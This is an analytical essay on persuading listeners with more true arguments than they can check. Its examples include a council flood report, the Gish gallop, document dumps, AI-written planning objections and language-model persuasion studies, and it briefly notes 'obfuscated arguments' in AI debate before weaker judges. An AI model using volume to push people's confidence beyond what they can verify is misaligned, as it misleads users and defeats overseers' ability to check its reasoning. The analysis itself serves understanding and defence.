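# Persuasion by more arguments than a listener can check

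## What it means to be given more arguments than one can check

Overload persuasion is a working name for changing a listener's belief by offering more reasons, or a longer chain of reasoning, than the listener can check. The persuader need not lie or exploit any of the biases that psychologists list. Debaters, trial lawyers and opponents of creationism each have their own name for some version of this kind of persuasion.

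A town councillor has one evening to read a 400-page report on whether the town should build a flood barrier before the council votes in the morning. She opens it in several places, follows the reasoning on each page, compares a few figures with last year's budget and finds nothing wrong. Every page she inspects is sound. The report recommends building the barrier, and she votes for it. She may well have voted correctly, but she is now confident in the whole report after checking only a small part of it.

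In January 2025, the city councillors of Dunedin, New Zealand, had four days, by the deputy mayor's account, to read a 1,200-page agenda before a three-day budget meeting. Miller interviewed several of them afterwards for *Process too pressured to make best decisions*. One, Sophie Barker, reads 50 pages an hour, so the agenda would take her at least 24 hours. One item, Dunedin City Council's *Draft Festival and Events Plan and Implementation Options* (2025), came with four attachments and described the current events budget of $569,900 a year as insufficient. To check that claim alone, a councillor had to go through an entire attachment of expenditure rationales. Late on the third day, another councillor, Carmen Houlahan, voted "yes, but I'm not sure which option it is".

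The flood report takes eight hours at Barker's pace. Brysbaert (2019) pooled 190 studies in *How many words do we read per minute?* and estimated that people silently read English non-fiction at an average of 238 words a minute. Guessing 300 words a page, an average reader would need nearly eight and a half hours for the report.

Checking also takes more work than reading. Besides reading the Dunedin agenda, Barker compared it with the previous long-term plan, researched the topics, emailed dozens of questions and made phone calls. A listener's checking capacity is the number of claims or steps she can verify with the time, knowledge and attention available, and it is far smaller than the number she can read. In four free hours, the councillor might read half the report or properly check ten of its claims. A hydrologist would check more of the flood modelling in that time, and the councillor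 herself would check less at midnight than at seven.

### Four conditions

Overload persuasion occurs when four things are true together:

1. Each item that the persuader offers is true, or at least passes inspection.
2. The influence does not need any known bias in order to work.
3. Checking everything would cost more than the listener's checking capacity.
4. The listener's belief moves further than the checked part warrants.

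An argument is valid-seeming if any single step the listener inspects looks correct, whether or not the whole argument is. The flood report may contain a mistake on a page the councillor never opened, or one that she read but lacks the training to recognise. The recommendation can also be wrong even if every page is true, because the authors chose which facts to include.

The condition about bias requires that the influence would still work on a listener with no biases, even if the actual listener has some. Nobody flattered or frightened the councillor. She doesn't have time to check the report in one evening, and neither would a level-headed person in her place.

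Whether an argument takes too much work to check depends on the listener as well as on the argument. A four-hundred-page document overloads a councillor who has one evening to read it, but not a team of auditors who have a month. So nobody can tell from a document alone whether it is an instance of overload persuasion.

The last condition matters most and is the hardest to apply. Suppose the councillor starts the evening undecided, with 50% confidence that the town should build, and ends it at 90%. The ten claims she checked justify only 60%, so the other 30 points came from material she did not check. Some of that increase may be justified, for example if the same engineers wrote the last three flood reports and those proved accurate. But she can check a track record too, so it belongs with the ten claims, and the question is how much of the increase remains after she has counted all such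 evidence. These figures are invented, and in practice nobody can measure exactly how much confidence is warranted.

Listeners given more than they can check may also refuse to agree. The Wairarapa Times-Age reported in *No time to vote* that two members of South Wairarapa District Council, also in New Zealand, voted against adopting the council's annual report because they had been given its 158 pages less than 24 hours earlier. The majority voted to adopt it. At Barker's pace, 158 pages takes a little over three hours to read, so the two members might have read the report, but checking a year of a council's finances takes longer.

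None of the four conditions concerns motive. One Dunedin councillor, Bill Acklin, told Miller that the agenda contained more detail than in the past because some of his colleagues had asked for it. Staff who answer such a request are trying to help. An author can produce overload persuasion deliberately or just by being conscientious and thorough, and in both cases the councillor receives more arguments than she can check.

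### Many separate reasons, or one long chain

Quantity comes in two forms, and they fail differently.

In argument flooding, the persuader presents many separate arguments for one conclusion, faster than anyone can answer or check them. The flood report might list 100 benefits of the barrier, such as protecting the primary school, lowering insurance premiums and keeping the bus depot dry. These arguments are convergent, so one can fail while the others still support the conclusion. If the councillor discovers that the insurance figure is wrong and crosses it out, 99 benefits remain and the case for the barrier is slightly weaker.

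The same 400 pages might instead hold one conjunctive argument, in which every step must be correct for the conclusion to follow. The first steps use rainfall records to estimate the worst storm in a century. Later steps use the storm to calculate the river's flow, then the height of the water at the bridge, the number of flooded houses, and finally the cost of the damage, which is larger than the price of the barrier. Suppose somebody entered the river's flow in the wrong units at step 31. Even if the first 30 steps are right and each later step follows from the one before it, the final figure is worthless. The barrier may still be a good idea, but these 400 pages give no reason to think so.

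What differs is how much the conclusion needs. A conclusion that rests on convergent arguments needs enough of them to be good, and can spare the rest. A conclusion at the end of a conjunctive argument needs all of its steps. So "nearly everything in here is correct" is excellent news about the list of benefits and close to no news about the chain of calculations. (Researchers who have AI systems argue before a less capable judge worry about an extreme case, the obfuscated argument, whose flaw neither its author nor an equally able opponent can locate.)

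Real documents mix convergent and conjunctive arguments, and the layout doesn't reliably show which is which. A hundred benefits under a hundred headings look convergent. But if they all depend on the same forecast of the town's population, an error in that forecast undermines them all, and the list is really a conjunctive argument that branches only at the end. A long chain of reasoning may also have a backup for one of its steps, such as a second estimate of the river's flow from an independent method. A councillor who has time for only one question would do well to ask which steps everything else depends on.

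### What ten random checks can find

In this example, the report has 100 steps, and the councillor checks ten of them, chosen at random so that nobody can predict which. We assume, generously, that she always finds the flaw if a step she checks has one.

If one of the 100 steps is flawed, the chance that it is among the ten she checks is 10%, so nine times out of ten she finds nothing wrong.

If there are ten flaws, her first check misses them all with probability 90/100, her second with probability 89/99, and so on down to 81/91 for the tenth. The product of those ten fractions is about 0.33, so she finds at least one flaw about 67% of the time. For N steps, m flaws and k checks the chance of missing every flaw is

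C(N − m, k) / C(N, k)

where C(a, b) is the number of ways to choose b things from a. The formula also gives the number of checks she would need in order to be 95% sure of catching something.

| Flaws among 100 steps | Chance that 10 checks find at least one | Checks needed for a 95% chance |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10% | 95 |
| 5 | 42% | 45 |
| 10 | 67% | 25 |
| 50 | over 99.9% | 5 |

Spot checks are therefore good at catching sloppy work but can easily miss a single mistake. That is fine for convergent arguments. If half of the 100 benefits were bogus, ten checks in a row would come up clean about once in 1,700 tries. A councillor who gets ten clean checks can be fairly sure that most of the benefits are real, which is all the conclusion requires, provided that the benefits are separate and large enough to matter.

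The same clean result is almost no evidence that a conjunctive argument is sound. Suppose she thinks the chain is equally likely to have no flaw or exactly one. Ten clean checks are certain in the first case and 90% likely in the second. By Bayes' rule, the standard formula for updating a probability on evidence, her whole evening of checking should raise her confidence that the chain is flawless from 50% to only about 53%. If she comes away feeling that the report has held up well, her belief has moved further than the checked part warrants, even though she has made no error that she would notice.

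A longer report makes a flaw harder to find. If there is one flaw, a reader's chance of finding it is the fraction of the steps she checks. If she checks 10 steps out of 100, her chance is 10%, and if the author adds 900 correct steps and she still checks only 10, it drops to 1%. The added steps hide the flaw equally well whether the author is trying to hide it or doesn't know it exists.

Actual checks are less reliable than the ones assumed so far. If checking a flawed step exposes the flaw only half the time, 10% falls to 5% and 67% falls to 41%. But a sensible councillor would check the steps that the conclusion depends on most, or those where somebody stands to gain from a particular answer, rather than choosing at random. This helps to the extent that she can tell which steps those are, and most of what she knows about that comes from the report.

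### The Gish gallop, spreading and document dumps

Eugenie Scott spent years taking calls from scientists who had agreed to debate creationists. She was executive director of the National Center for Science Education (NCSE), an American organisation that supports the teaching of evolution. In *Debates and the Globetrotters*, Scott (1994) named the usual format of these debates the "Gish Gallop", after Duane Gish of the Institute for Creation Research. The creationist speaks for 45 minutes or an hour, and the scientist cannot answer it all in the time the format allows.

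Scott explained that a claim takes far less work to make than to rebut. A creationist can say in one sentence that the palaeontologist Stephen Jay Gould has denied that the fossil record supports gradual evolution. The scientist must then explain, to listeners who may know very little biology, that Gould was disputing the rate of evolution and not its occurrence, and that a famous name does not settle a scientific question. If the scientist answers several such claims, the audience remembers the one left unanswered. Scott called this the "Yeah, but..." syndrome. Her remedy was to limit the claims to what could be answered in the time available, with ten minutes on a single topic, a five-minute rebuttal and a two-minute reply. She wrote that the Institute refused to debate whenever it was offered this format.

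The Gish gallop contains more arguments than an opponent can answer or an audience can check, but it is a precursor of overload persuasion and not a pure case of it. Scott, who was drawing on experience and had no measurements, wrote that in the worst cases most of the audience left believing that evolution was in crisis. If so, their beliefs moved too far. But the gallop she described also contained "torrents of error" and half-truths that survived because the audience could not recognise them. She also described halls full of supporters who had come by church bus to cheer for their own champion, so loyalty may explain much of the effect.

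Scott later described the gallop in a way that allowed for accurate claims as well as false ones. In *Confronting Creationism* (2004), she still wrote of "misconception after misconception". By 2023, she was describing the gallop to the Los Angeles Times as "a ton of information, accurate or not", in a remark that NCSE reprinted. The newspaper column ended with a 1982 debate in Tucson in which the biologist Kenneth Miller used the tactic against Gish, who could not keep up.

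Debaters use the same imbalance as a technique in competitive policy debate, in which teams of American students argue over a policy proposal. They call it spreading, a blend of "speed" and "reading". A former competitor told the USC Digital Folklore Archives that speakers read out evidence at 300 to 400 words a minute. At 340 words a minute, a six-minute speech contains 2,040 words. An adult reading silently at Brysbaert's average rate would need more than eight and a half minutes to read them.

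Speaking fast helps debaters because of how judges treat unanswered arguments. One tournament's *General Debate Judge Guide* says that an argument the other side leaves unanswered is "automatically considered true", even if the judge personally disagrees with it. Opponents must therefore spend time on each extra argument or concede it. Under the same guide, dropping an argument does not by itself lose the round, and a team with more arguments must still show that the ones it is winning matter more.

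The 3NR's *Why Do Debaters Speak So Fast* (2020) reprints a scene from *The Topeka School*, a novel by the former champion debater Ben Lerner, that shows how this convention affects the quality of argument. A boy argues that a plan to enforce child support would overburden the family courts, that this would lead to civil collapse, and that the collapse would lead to nuclear war. This conjunctive argument is very weak, and a listener who stopped to examine any step could refute it. It survives because the boy makes it alongside many others and his opponents may not get to it.

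Spreading is designed to present more arguments than listeners can check, and it does not rely on bias. But the arguments do not have to pass inspection or change anyone's beliefs. The judge can vote for the nuclear-war team without believing its argument, because the convention determines the result directly. Debaters partly relieve the overload by sharing the text of their speeches so that others can read along.

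Lerner's narrator compares the practice to the warnings an announcer races through at the end of a drug advertisement, which the company discloses in a way meant to keep listeners from taking them in. Litigants can do something similar on a larger scale. Before an American civil trial, each side must hand over relevant documents on request, and a party with something to hide can bury it among other documents. Lawyers call this a document dump. Since 1980, Rule 34 of the Federal Rules of Civil Procedure has required parties to produce documents as they ordinarily keep them or to organise and label them to match the request. The drafting committee cited a 1977 bar association report that it was "apparently not rare" for parties to mix critical documents with others to obscure their significance.

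In *Murphy et al v. Minnesota Department of Human Services et al* (2018), a case in Minnesota's federal district court, the plaintiffs complained that the state had sent them 169,476 documents, totaling 2,599,281 pages, 38 days before the deadline for questioning witnesses. Reading them at 50 pages an hour would take about 52,000 hours. Magistrate Judge Becky Thorson refused to call it a document dump because she saw no evidence that the state had deliberately mixed irrelevant documents with relevant ones, and the material appeared to match what the plaintiffs had requested. Overload persuasion, unlike a document dump as she understood the term, does not imply a purpose.

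Format, like length, can overload a reader. In a 2025 case, *Pincus Law Group v. MJ Connections*, one side objected to more than 12,000 pages that it could not search electronically, and alleged that most were unrelated to its request. If the pages had been searchable, reviewing them might have taken an afternoon. EDRM, an organisation for lawyers who work with electronic evidence, published the competing accounts, and JD Supra's *This Week in eDiscovery* reported that the court granted relief.

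A document dump clearly meets three of the conditions. The documents are genuine, the tactic needs no bias, and the receiving lawyers cannot feasibly check everything. It usually fails the fourth because the sender is not arguing for anything. The lawyers don't form a belief they would have formed if they had found the right memo, whereas the councillor forms a belief that is stronger than her checking supports.

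Councils now receive more arguments than they can check from the public as well as from their own staff. Peters, in *Drowning AI tide*, reports that one AI-driven campaign produced at least 1,588 objections to a single planning application in Manchester. The Planning Advisory Service, in its *Guidelines for AI Platforms Generating Planning Representations*, asks AI developers to keep such objections to between 800 and 1,000 words. If the Manchester letters had all been 800 words long, a planning officer would have needed about 89 hours to read them. The service also warns that some AI-written letters cite policies or court cases that do not exist, which an officer can detect by looking them up. Accurate letters would be harder to deal with, because 1,600 of them look like 1,600 separate arguments for the same conclusion, though a single campaign may have only four or five objections. An officer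 who counts letters will end up further from the truth than one who reads a handful and lists the reasons.

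## How volume differs from deception, selective evidence and bias

A planning officer who has to deal with 1,588 AI-written objections to a development could find several things wrong with them. Some might cite court cases that don't exist, some may be written to alarm her, all of them leave out the arguments for the development, and there are too many to read. If she just calls the campaign manipulative, her colleagues won't know which of these problems she means.

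People use "manipulation" for all of these. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Ethics of Manipulation* begins with Irving, who has tried giving Tonya reasons to change her plans, without success. It lists ten tactics he might use next, such as exaggerating, making her feel guilty, doing her a small favour first or threatening to sulk. None of the ten involves giving her more reasons than she can check.

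False content, one-sided selection, overload and exploiting a bias often occur together, but they are easier to understand as four separate features, each of which can be present whether or not the others are.

### One switch at a time

Suppose the councillor has to vote on the flood barrier, and the consultants who advise her have only one switch on.

If the only problem is false content, they send her one page that covers both sides in neutral language but gives the cost as $4 million, when the builder quoted $9 million. They may have lied or mistyped. Either way, she could find the error with one phone call to the builder.

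With selection alone, the page lists five real benefits and leaves out that the barrier would push floodwater into the next village. She has time to check all five, but doing so won't help her, because the fact she needs isn't on the page.

When bias is the only problem, the page is true and complete, and she reads in it that the barrier would keep 90% of homes dry in a severe storm. If the consultants had written that 10% of homes would flood, she would have voted against it. The Stanford Encyclopedia gives a medical example of this framing effect: some evidence suggests that patients are more likely to choose an operation with a 90% survival rate than one with a 10% fatality rate. The two descriptions contain the same information, so a listener without the bias would make the same choice after hearing either.

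In a case of overload alone, the consultants send 400 accurate, neutrally worded pages containing every fact they have on both sides. As before, she ends the evening 90% confident when her ten checks justify only 60%.

Each of these problems needs a different remedy. A phone call corrects the false cost, an opponent of the barrier would mention the omitted village, and rewording one sentence removes the biased framing. Checking the 400 pages would take a month or a team of auditors, and an opponent might make the problem worse by sending 400 pages of his own.

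### Common combinations

Persuaders seldom use overload alone. It probably occurs most often with selection, because anyone with a case to argue has reason to leave out the other side and to go on at length. The Manchester letters combine the two. The Gish gallop adds false content.

Overload also makes the other methods easier to use. A reader will check a false figure in a one-page memo but will probably never check the same figure on page 312. The consultants can even admit on page 312 that the barrier would flood the next village. They can then truthfully say that they left nothing out, although the councillor is almost as unlikely to learn about the flooding as if they had omitted it.

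The firehose of falsehood combines volume, deception, selective evidence and bias. Paul and Matthews (2016) used the phrase in *The Russian "Firehose of Falsehood" Propaganda Model*, a study for the American research organisation RAND, to describe propaganda that Russia sends out rapidly, repetitively and in great volume through many channels, without regard for the truth. RAND's *Beyond the Headlines* (2016), an account of a talk by Paul, adds that the propagandists do not try to be consistent. After the airliner MH17 came down over Ukraine, they put out competing explanations and accusations, partly to see which would catch on. A propagandist who only wants to cause confusion differs from someone using overload persuasion, who wants the listener to reach a particular conclusion.

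Paul told his audience that "volume is associated with persuasiveness". The firehose is poor evidence for this because its messages are also false, repeated and apparently from many sources, so its success doesn't show how much volume contributed. Repetition may explain much of its success. *Lies, Damned Lies, and Distributional Language Statistics* (Jones and Bergen, 2024), a review of research on persuasion by language models, cites psychological studies suggesting that mere exposure to an argument can make it more believable because it becomes familiar. But repeating a claim doesn't give listeners more to check, since they only need to check it once.

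| | False content | One-sided selection | Known bias | Overload |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Surgeon who quotes only the survival rate | off | off | on | off |
| AI-written planning objections | sometimes | on | sometimes | on |
| Gish gallop | on | on | sometimes | on |
| Firehose of falsehood | on | on | on | on |
| Document dump | off | off | off | on |

The document dump has only overload switched on, but it isn't persuasion.

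### Whether a pure case exists

The 400-page report with every fact on both sides was meant to be a pure case of overload persuasion, but it may not be one. If every fact is true and none is missing, the recommendation should be right, and the consultants have only persuaded the councillor of the truth.

But people can draw a wrong conclusion from facts that are true and complete. Suppose a man hands her a full and accurate record of 10,000 coin flips and tells her that heads came up more often than tails. In fact, tails won by 5,010 to 4,990, and he miscounted. She compares 20 entries with a video of the flips, finds all 20 correct and believes him. Every entry is true, and he left none out. No bias is needed either, because nobody can settle the question from 20 entries. The only false statement is the conclusion. (If a false conclusion counted as false content, nobody could ever mislead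 anyone with purely true statements, and the switch would be useless.)

The same 20 entries would be quite good evidence about whether the coin was heavily biased. A complete record overloads her only if she wants to know something she can't learn from a sample.

Even when the recommendation is right, a councillor may be too confident in it. If she is 90% sure when the evidence supports only 60%, she will give too little weight to a hydrologist who raises a new problem the following week.

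Pure cases are possible but probably rare. The most likely example is an official report whose authors have no stake in the answer. But someone still decides what goes first, and a reader who will never finish the report sees mostly that. The order of the pages can therefore have the same effect as selecting evidence, even when nothing is missing. The councillor's report is a pure case only because she opens it at random.

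### Filtered evidence and the sceptical buyer

Someone might therefore object that overload is just filtered evidence in large quantities, meaning true evidence selected by someone who wants the listener to reach a particular conclusion. Every persuader chooses what to include, and there are already good theories about how to interpret evidence chosen this way.

Eliezer Yudkowsky, a writer on rationality and AI, gives an example of selective evidence in *What Evidence Filtered Evidence?*, an essay on the website Read the Sequences. A coin comes up heads either two-thirds or one-third of the time, with both equally likely at the start. Someone flips it ten times and tells a listener that the 4th, 6th and 9th flips were heads. Yudkowsky says the probability that the coin is biased toward heads could now be almost anything, because it depends on how the speaker chose which flips to report.

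The calculation supports him. If the speaker picked those three flips before seeing how they landed, three heads favour the heads-biased coin by 8 to 1, which makes it 89% likely. If he reports every head he saw, the other seven flips were tails, and the probability falls to about 6%. If he reports three heads chosen at random whenever he saw at least three, it is about 59%. He says the same words in all three cases, so a listener should update on the fact that this speaker chose to say them, as well as on the flips.

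Yudkowsky warned against using filtering as an excuse to ignore every unwelcome argument. Nearly all arguments come from someone who selected them, so that objection would apply to nearly all of them.

In the LessWrong discussion of *What Evidence Filtered Evidence*, one participant described how the probability a listener assigns to a hired arguer's conclusion changes as he speaks. It rises with each point, then drops sharply when he says "Therefore...", because the listener now knows that he has no more points to make. This works only if the listener can follow him to the end. A councillor who runs out of time before finishing a report never learns what she could have inferred about its weakest parts from reading it all.

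Milgrom (1981), in *Good News and Bad News*, proved a stronger result about a salesman who has N pieces of data about a product. He can conceal any of them or be as vague as he likes, but he can't say anything false. His commission grows with the amount the buyer purchases, and she purchases more if she thinks the product is better. Milgrom showed that when both respond sensibly to each other's strategy, the salesman discloses everything that matters to her decision.

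The proof is short. The salesman always has the option of telling her everything, so whatever he says instead must leave her with at least as high an opinion of the product as the full data would:

E[quality | his report] ≥ E[quality | all the data]

But the buyer knows how the seller behaves, so her opinion is correct on average, and the two quantities have the same average. If one quantity is never below another and their averages are equal, the two must be equal practically every time. This happens because the buyer assumes that whatever the seller withholds is bad for the product, so he gains nothing by withholding it.

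Milgrom pointed out that this requires the buyer to be able to detect concealment, as if she could verify the seller's statement "I have reported everything I know." She must also be able to take in everything the seller discloses. Yudkowsky's listener can also follow every statement, and only has to work out why the speaker chose it.

A listener can guard against selective evidence by assuming the worst about anything missing, but if she can't check everything she is given, this can produce overload. A sceptical councillor who does this gives the consultants a strong reason to include as much as they can, and she gets 400 pages. If she complains that they selected their evidence, they will send her the remaining 4,000 pages.

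Milgrom also analysed a buyer who can take in only k of the N pieces of data. In one equilibrium, the salesman reports the k most favourable ones, and the buyer assumes that the rest are no better than the least favourable of those. The same reasoning is useful for reading the summary at the front of a long report. If the consultants chose their ten best points for it, nothing in the rest of the report is stronger than the weakest of those ten. But Milgrom did not allow the salesman to report more than k pieces of data, so the salesman could not give the buyer more than the buyer could take in.

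Suppose a salesman can send a buyer all 1,000 pieces of his data, at most one of which is damaging, and she can check only ten. If she would notice an omission and assume the worst, he includes any damaging piece. She then has a 1% chance of finding it. If she began undecided about whether a damaging piece exists, ten clean checks should lower her probability that it does from 50% only to 49.7%. A perfect reasoner in her position wouldn't be fooled, but she would learn almost nothing about whether a damaging piece exists, even though the salesman sent her everything.

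Length is weaker evidence of concealment than a gap is, because honest council staff also write long reports. Milgrom's buyer is suspicious when a seller stays silent. A listener could be just as suspicious of length and assume that anyone who sends 1,000 facts is hiding one of them, but she would then wrongly suspect honest staff too.

Selective evidence can persuade a listener without overloading him. *Towards Strategic Persuasion with Language Models* (Cheng and You, 2025) draws on Bayesian persuasion, a theory in which the persuader commits in advance to a rule for what he will reveal, and the listener knows the rule and updates perfectly on what he is shown. For example, suppose 30 of 100 towns would benefit from a barrier, and councillors vote for one if they are at least 50% confident that their town would benefit. A consultant designs a study that gives a favourable result in all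 30 of those towns and in 30 of the other 70, and he tells the councillors these rates. A town with a favourable result then has a 50% chance of benefiting, so 60 towns build a barrier although only 30 should.

Nobody lied to these councillors or gave them too much to read, and they were exactly as confident as the evidence warranted. When persuasion works by overload, the listener's confidence doesn't match the evidence. Cheng and You had language models play both persuader and listener, and found that stronger models achieved larger gains as persuaders. But a listener who always updates on the whole signal, as the theory requires, can't be overloaded.

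Overload is not merely a kind of selection, because supplying the missing evidence corrects selection but makes overload worse. The objection is still partly correct, since somebody always selects the evidence and long documents give their writers new ways to do it.

### Whether it is a bias to be moved by quantity

A listener who is more impressed by forty weak reasons than by four good ones seems to be biased already. If so, overload persuasion exploits a bias, and the separate switch is unnecessary.

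The usual reply is that an unbiased reasoner with one evening to check the arguments would face the same limit. A bias is an error that tends in a predictable direction, and having only four free hours is not an error. Training the councillor to recognise biases would not help her read faster.

This explains why she may miss a flaw, but not why she ends the evening at 90% when a perfect reasoner with the same ten checks would have stopped at 60%. She made some mistake, but could she have made it without being biased?

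A councillor who has time to check only ten of the 100 benefits claimed in a consultants' report could be persuaded too much without being biased, because working out what those ten checks warrant also takes time. She would have to find out whether the 100 benefits all depend on the same population forecast, which may take longer than checking ten claims. So she makes a rough estimate, which may be too high or too low, and another councillor with the same report might reach a different one. If such mistakes balanced out, they would not be a bias. Overload would still have persuaded some councillors too much, but the consultants would gain nothing on average by making the report longer.

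Persuaders who rely on volume gain on average only if their listeners' mistakes mostly benefit them. A councillor might use the rule that a longer report usually means somebody did more work. The rule may have served her well for years with honest staff, but it fails when consultants who know she uses it add 200 pages of accurate padding. Some psychologists would call her reliance on the rule a bias, and others would call it a sensible shortcut that the consultants exploited.

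The reply therefore shows that the limit on checking isn't a bias, but it only partly shows the same for the extra confidence. Experiments would have to establish whether listeners consistently move too far as arguments accumulate. If they do, it is reasonable to call that tendency a bias. But correcting it would only lower the councillor's confidence to 60%, leaving her properly unsure whether to build the barrier and still unaware of what was on page 312.

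### Misleading people with true statements

People can deceive without saying anything false. *Artful Paltering* (Rogers, Zeckhauser and colleagues, 2017) defines paltering as the active use of truthful statements to convey a misleading impression. In one example, a recruiter has interviewed ten people and found that only Claire can do the job. When Claire begins to negotiate, the recruiter tells her that more than 100 people applied and that the ten with the strongest credentials got interviews. Both statements are true, but they give Claire the false impression that the recruiter has other good candidates.

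Rogers and colleagues distinguish this from lying by commission and lying by omission. The recruiter would lie by commission if they claimed that three other people could have the job, and by omission if they stayed silent when Claire remarked that there must be many other qualified candidates.

The recruiter deceives Claire with true statements. The consultants' pages are also true, but their effect on the councillor depends on their length. The recruiter needs only two sentences, and Claire could verify both and still be misled, because her mistake comes from what they imply. If the consultants cut their 400 pages to two sentences, the councillor could check both and believe no more than they warrant. The recruiter also knows there is no other good candidate, while the consultants may believe everything they wrote, including the recommendation.

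Persuasion by volume is sometimes also deception. Consultants who know that their case is thin, and add accurate appendices to make it look thorough, are paltering, which means misleading people with true statements. Rogers and colleagues report that people who paltered focused on the truth of their statements, while the people they had misled judged paltering about as harshly as outright lying. A councillor who found out about the padding might feel the same. These findings, though not the definition of paltering, call for some caution because Francesca Gino co-authored the paper. Many Co-Authors' *Living #49* is a page for her co-authors to report where the paper's data came from and why they did or did not retract it.

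Volume is harder to distinguish from deception if the definition of deception leaves out intention. Jones and Bergen leave it out because it is unclear whether language models have intentions. They define manipulation as covert persuasion that exploits vulnerabilities in someone's decision-making, and deception as manipulation that induces false beliefs. Suppose a shortage of time counts as a vulnerability, and the councillor doesn't realise that the consultants are exploiting it. They then deceive her if they persuade her that a bad barrier is a good idea, but not if the barrier is a good idea. Yet she reads the same report and reasons in the same way in both cases. Jones and Bergen acknowledge that there may be no clear line between rational and manipulative persuasion, and give the selective use of facts as an example.

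### Overload without a persuader

A person can also have too much to check when nobody is trying to persuade her. "Epistemic flooding" is a term from recent philosophical work on social media for environments in which people routinely face more information than they can process carefully. A single long report doesn't count, because the excess has to be ongoing.

The councillor's phone might be an example. Over a month, she scrolls past several hundred posts about the river from neighbours, journalists and the canoe club. By the end, she is sure the water is higher than it used to be, and she may be right, but she never looked into it. Nobody set out to convince her. The social media company's algorithm chose the posts to keep her scrolling, and its designers have no opinion about flood barriers.

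Epistemic flooding helps persuaders because it uses up the time a listener needs for checking claims. If her feed and inbox have already taken half the evening she has for checking a report by consultants, she can check five of its claims instead of ten. The consultants can then overload her with a shorter report, even if they wrote none of the posts in her feed.

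## What a reasoner with limited time should conclude from many arguments

A councillor who has time for only five checks before she votes in the morning shouldn't ignore the arguments she didn't check. An unchecked argument is evidence for its conclusion if people are more likely to come up with such an argument when the conclusion is true than when it is false. How much weight she should give ten such arguments depends on where they came from.

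### Ten arguments in odds form

Bayes' rule is easiest to apply with odds. Odds of 3 to 1 mean a probability of 75%. To update on a piece of evidence, a reasoner multiplies her odds by its likelihood ratio, which is how many times more probable the evidence is if the conclusion is true than if it is false:

odds after = odds before × likelihood ratio

Suppose the councillor starts at even odds, 1 to 1, that the town should build the flood barrier. The consultants give her ten arguments for building it, each 1.5 times as likely to turn up if the barrier is a good idea as if it is a bad one. One argument would raise her odds to 1.5 to 1, or 60%. Suppose also that nobody selected the ten and that they are independent, meaning that for someone who knew whether the barrier was a good idea, hearing one argument would not make the others any more or less likely. She can then multiply by 1.5 ten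 times, which gives about 58 to 1, or 98%, so ten weak arguments can justify near certainty even if she checks none of them.

If all ten arguments rest on one source, such as a single population forecast, they amount to one piece of evidence, and she should stop at 60%. If the consultants could have found ten equally good arguments for either side, she would have received ten whatever the truth was. She can then learn nothing from the number of arguments, and the same would be true of a hundred.

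| What lies behind the ten arguments | Odds | Probability |
|---|---|---|
| Ten independent sources | 58 to 1 | 98% |
| Five independent sources | 7.6 to 1 | 88% |
| Two independent sources | 2.25 to 1 | 69% |
| One source | 1.5 to 1 | 60% |
| Consultants who could have found ten for either side | 1 to 1 | 50% |

She rarely knows which row she is in, and even a slight suspicion can greatly change how confident she should be. Suppose impartial consultants would find each argument 60% of the time if the barrier is a good idea and 40% of the time if it is a bad one. Even if it is a good idea, they would find all ten only about 0.6% of the time. Now suppose there is a 1% chance that these consultants would have produced ten arguments either way. The probability that she receives ten is then about 1.6% if the barrier is good and 1.01% if it is bad. The ratio of these probabilities is less than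 1.6, so she should be 61% confident that the barrier is a good idea, instead of 98%.

The suspicion matters so much because impartial consultants would be very unlikely to find all ten arguments. If they instead found each argument 90% of the time for a good barrier and 60% of the time for a bad one, the ratio would still be 1.5, but a full set would be much less surprising. The same 1% suspicion would then lower her confidence only from 98% to 96%, and a 10% suspicion would lower it to 80%.

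Suppose she decides that the consultants could have argued either side equally well, which leaves her at a 50% probability that the barrier is a good idea. She checks two of the arguments, and both hold. Most arguments for a bad barrier are accurate too, so assume that an argument passes her check 95% of the time if the barrier is a good idea and 85% of the time if it is a bad one. Each pass multiplies her odds by 0.95/0.85, or about 1.12, so two passes raise her probability only to about 56%. If she checked all ten and they all held, it would reach 75%.

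A failed check is three times as likely if the barrier is a bad idea, so one failure cuts her odds that it is a good idea to a third of what they were, cancelling about ten passes. She would learn more by checking a claim that has a good chance of failing if the barrier is a bad idea. If such a claim passes 95% of the time for a good barrier and 50% for a bad one, a single pass raises her confidence to 66%, more than the two ordinary passes did.

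### Logical omniscience

These calculations use standard probability theory, which doesn't fit someone like the councillor because it assumes logical omniscience, meaning that a reasoner already knows every consequence of what she believes. Such a reasoner could learn from new facts in the report but not from its reasoning. If she already knew the rainfall records and the price of concrete, and the case for the barrier followed from them, she wouldn't need the 400-page report to reach its conclusion.

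In *Logical Induction*, Garrabrant, Benson-Tilsen and colleagues (2016) give two reasons we might not know a computer's output even though we know its program. The input may depend on a coin toss we didn't see, and no amount of thinking would tell us how the coin landed. Or the program may calculate whether the 87,653rd digit of π is odd or even, which we could work out by thinking alone but haven't.

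Probability theory can represent uncertainty about the coin but not about the digit. If A implies B, the theory requires B to be at least as probable as A. Suppose the 87,653rd digit is a 7. In standard logic, every statement implies every mathematical truth, so "1 + 1 = 2" implies that the digit is a 7. A perfect Bayesian must therefore be as sure of the digit as she is that 1 + 1 = 2.

The councillor, like everybody, has both kinds of uncertainty. Whether the river rose two metres in 1987 is an empirical question, like the coin, and whether step 31 of the flood calculation follows from step 30 is a logical one, like the digit. In *Logical omniscience*, Schwarz points out that nobody observes degrees of belief directly, and that the evidence against logical omniscience is ordinary behaviour, such as miscounting your change and accusing the cashier of getting it wrong.

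The statistician I. J. Good recognised the problem by 1950 and proposed a weaker standard of consistency for limited reasoners. The philosopher Ian Hacking proposed another in 1967. Roughly, Hacking required people to respect a logical connection only once they know about it. By this standard, the councillor isn't irrational if she is only 50% confident in a correct calculation she hasn't followed through. Once she has followed it through, she has to bring her other beliefs into line with it.

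Garrabrant and colleagues object that relaxing the rule leaves open what probability to assign before anyone has proved the connection. The councillor needs to know this about the pages she hasn't checked.

Garrabrant and colleagues answer by treating a reasoner's probabilities as prices in a market. A share in a mathematical statement pays $1 if the statement is true and nothing if it is false, so a reasoner who is 50% confident will buy or sell shares at 50 cents. A slow process proves theorems one after another, and the reasoner has to set sensible prices before the proofs arrive. They call the reasoner a logical inductor if no trading strategy that a computer could run efficiently can make unlimited profits from her while risking only a limited amount. They prove that an algorithm can meet this standard.

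A logical inductor learns to use statistics where it can't yet calculate. If it has no quick way to find distant digits of π, it learns to assign a probability of about 10% to a given one being a 7. The councillor could treat unchecked steps in the same way. If 99% of the steps in the consultants' past calculations were correct, she can give each new step a 99% chance of being correct. But a good record on single steps can be a poor reason to trust a long calculation. If errors are independent, a chain of 100 such steps has only about a 37% chance of containing no error. At 99.9% per step, the chance is about 90%.

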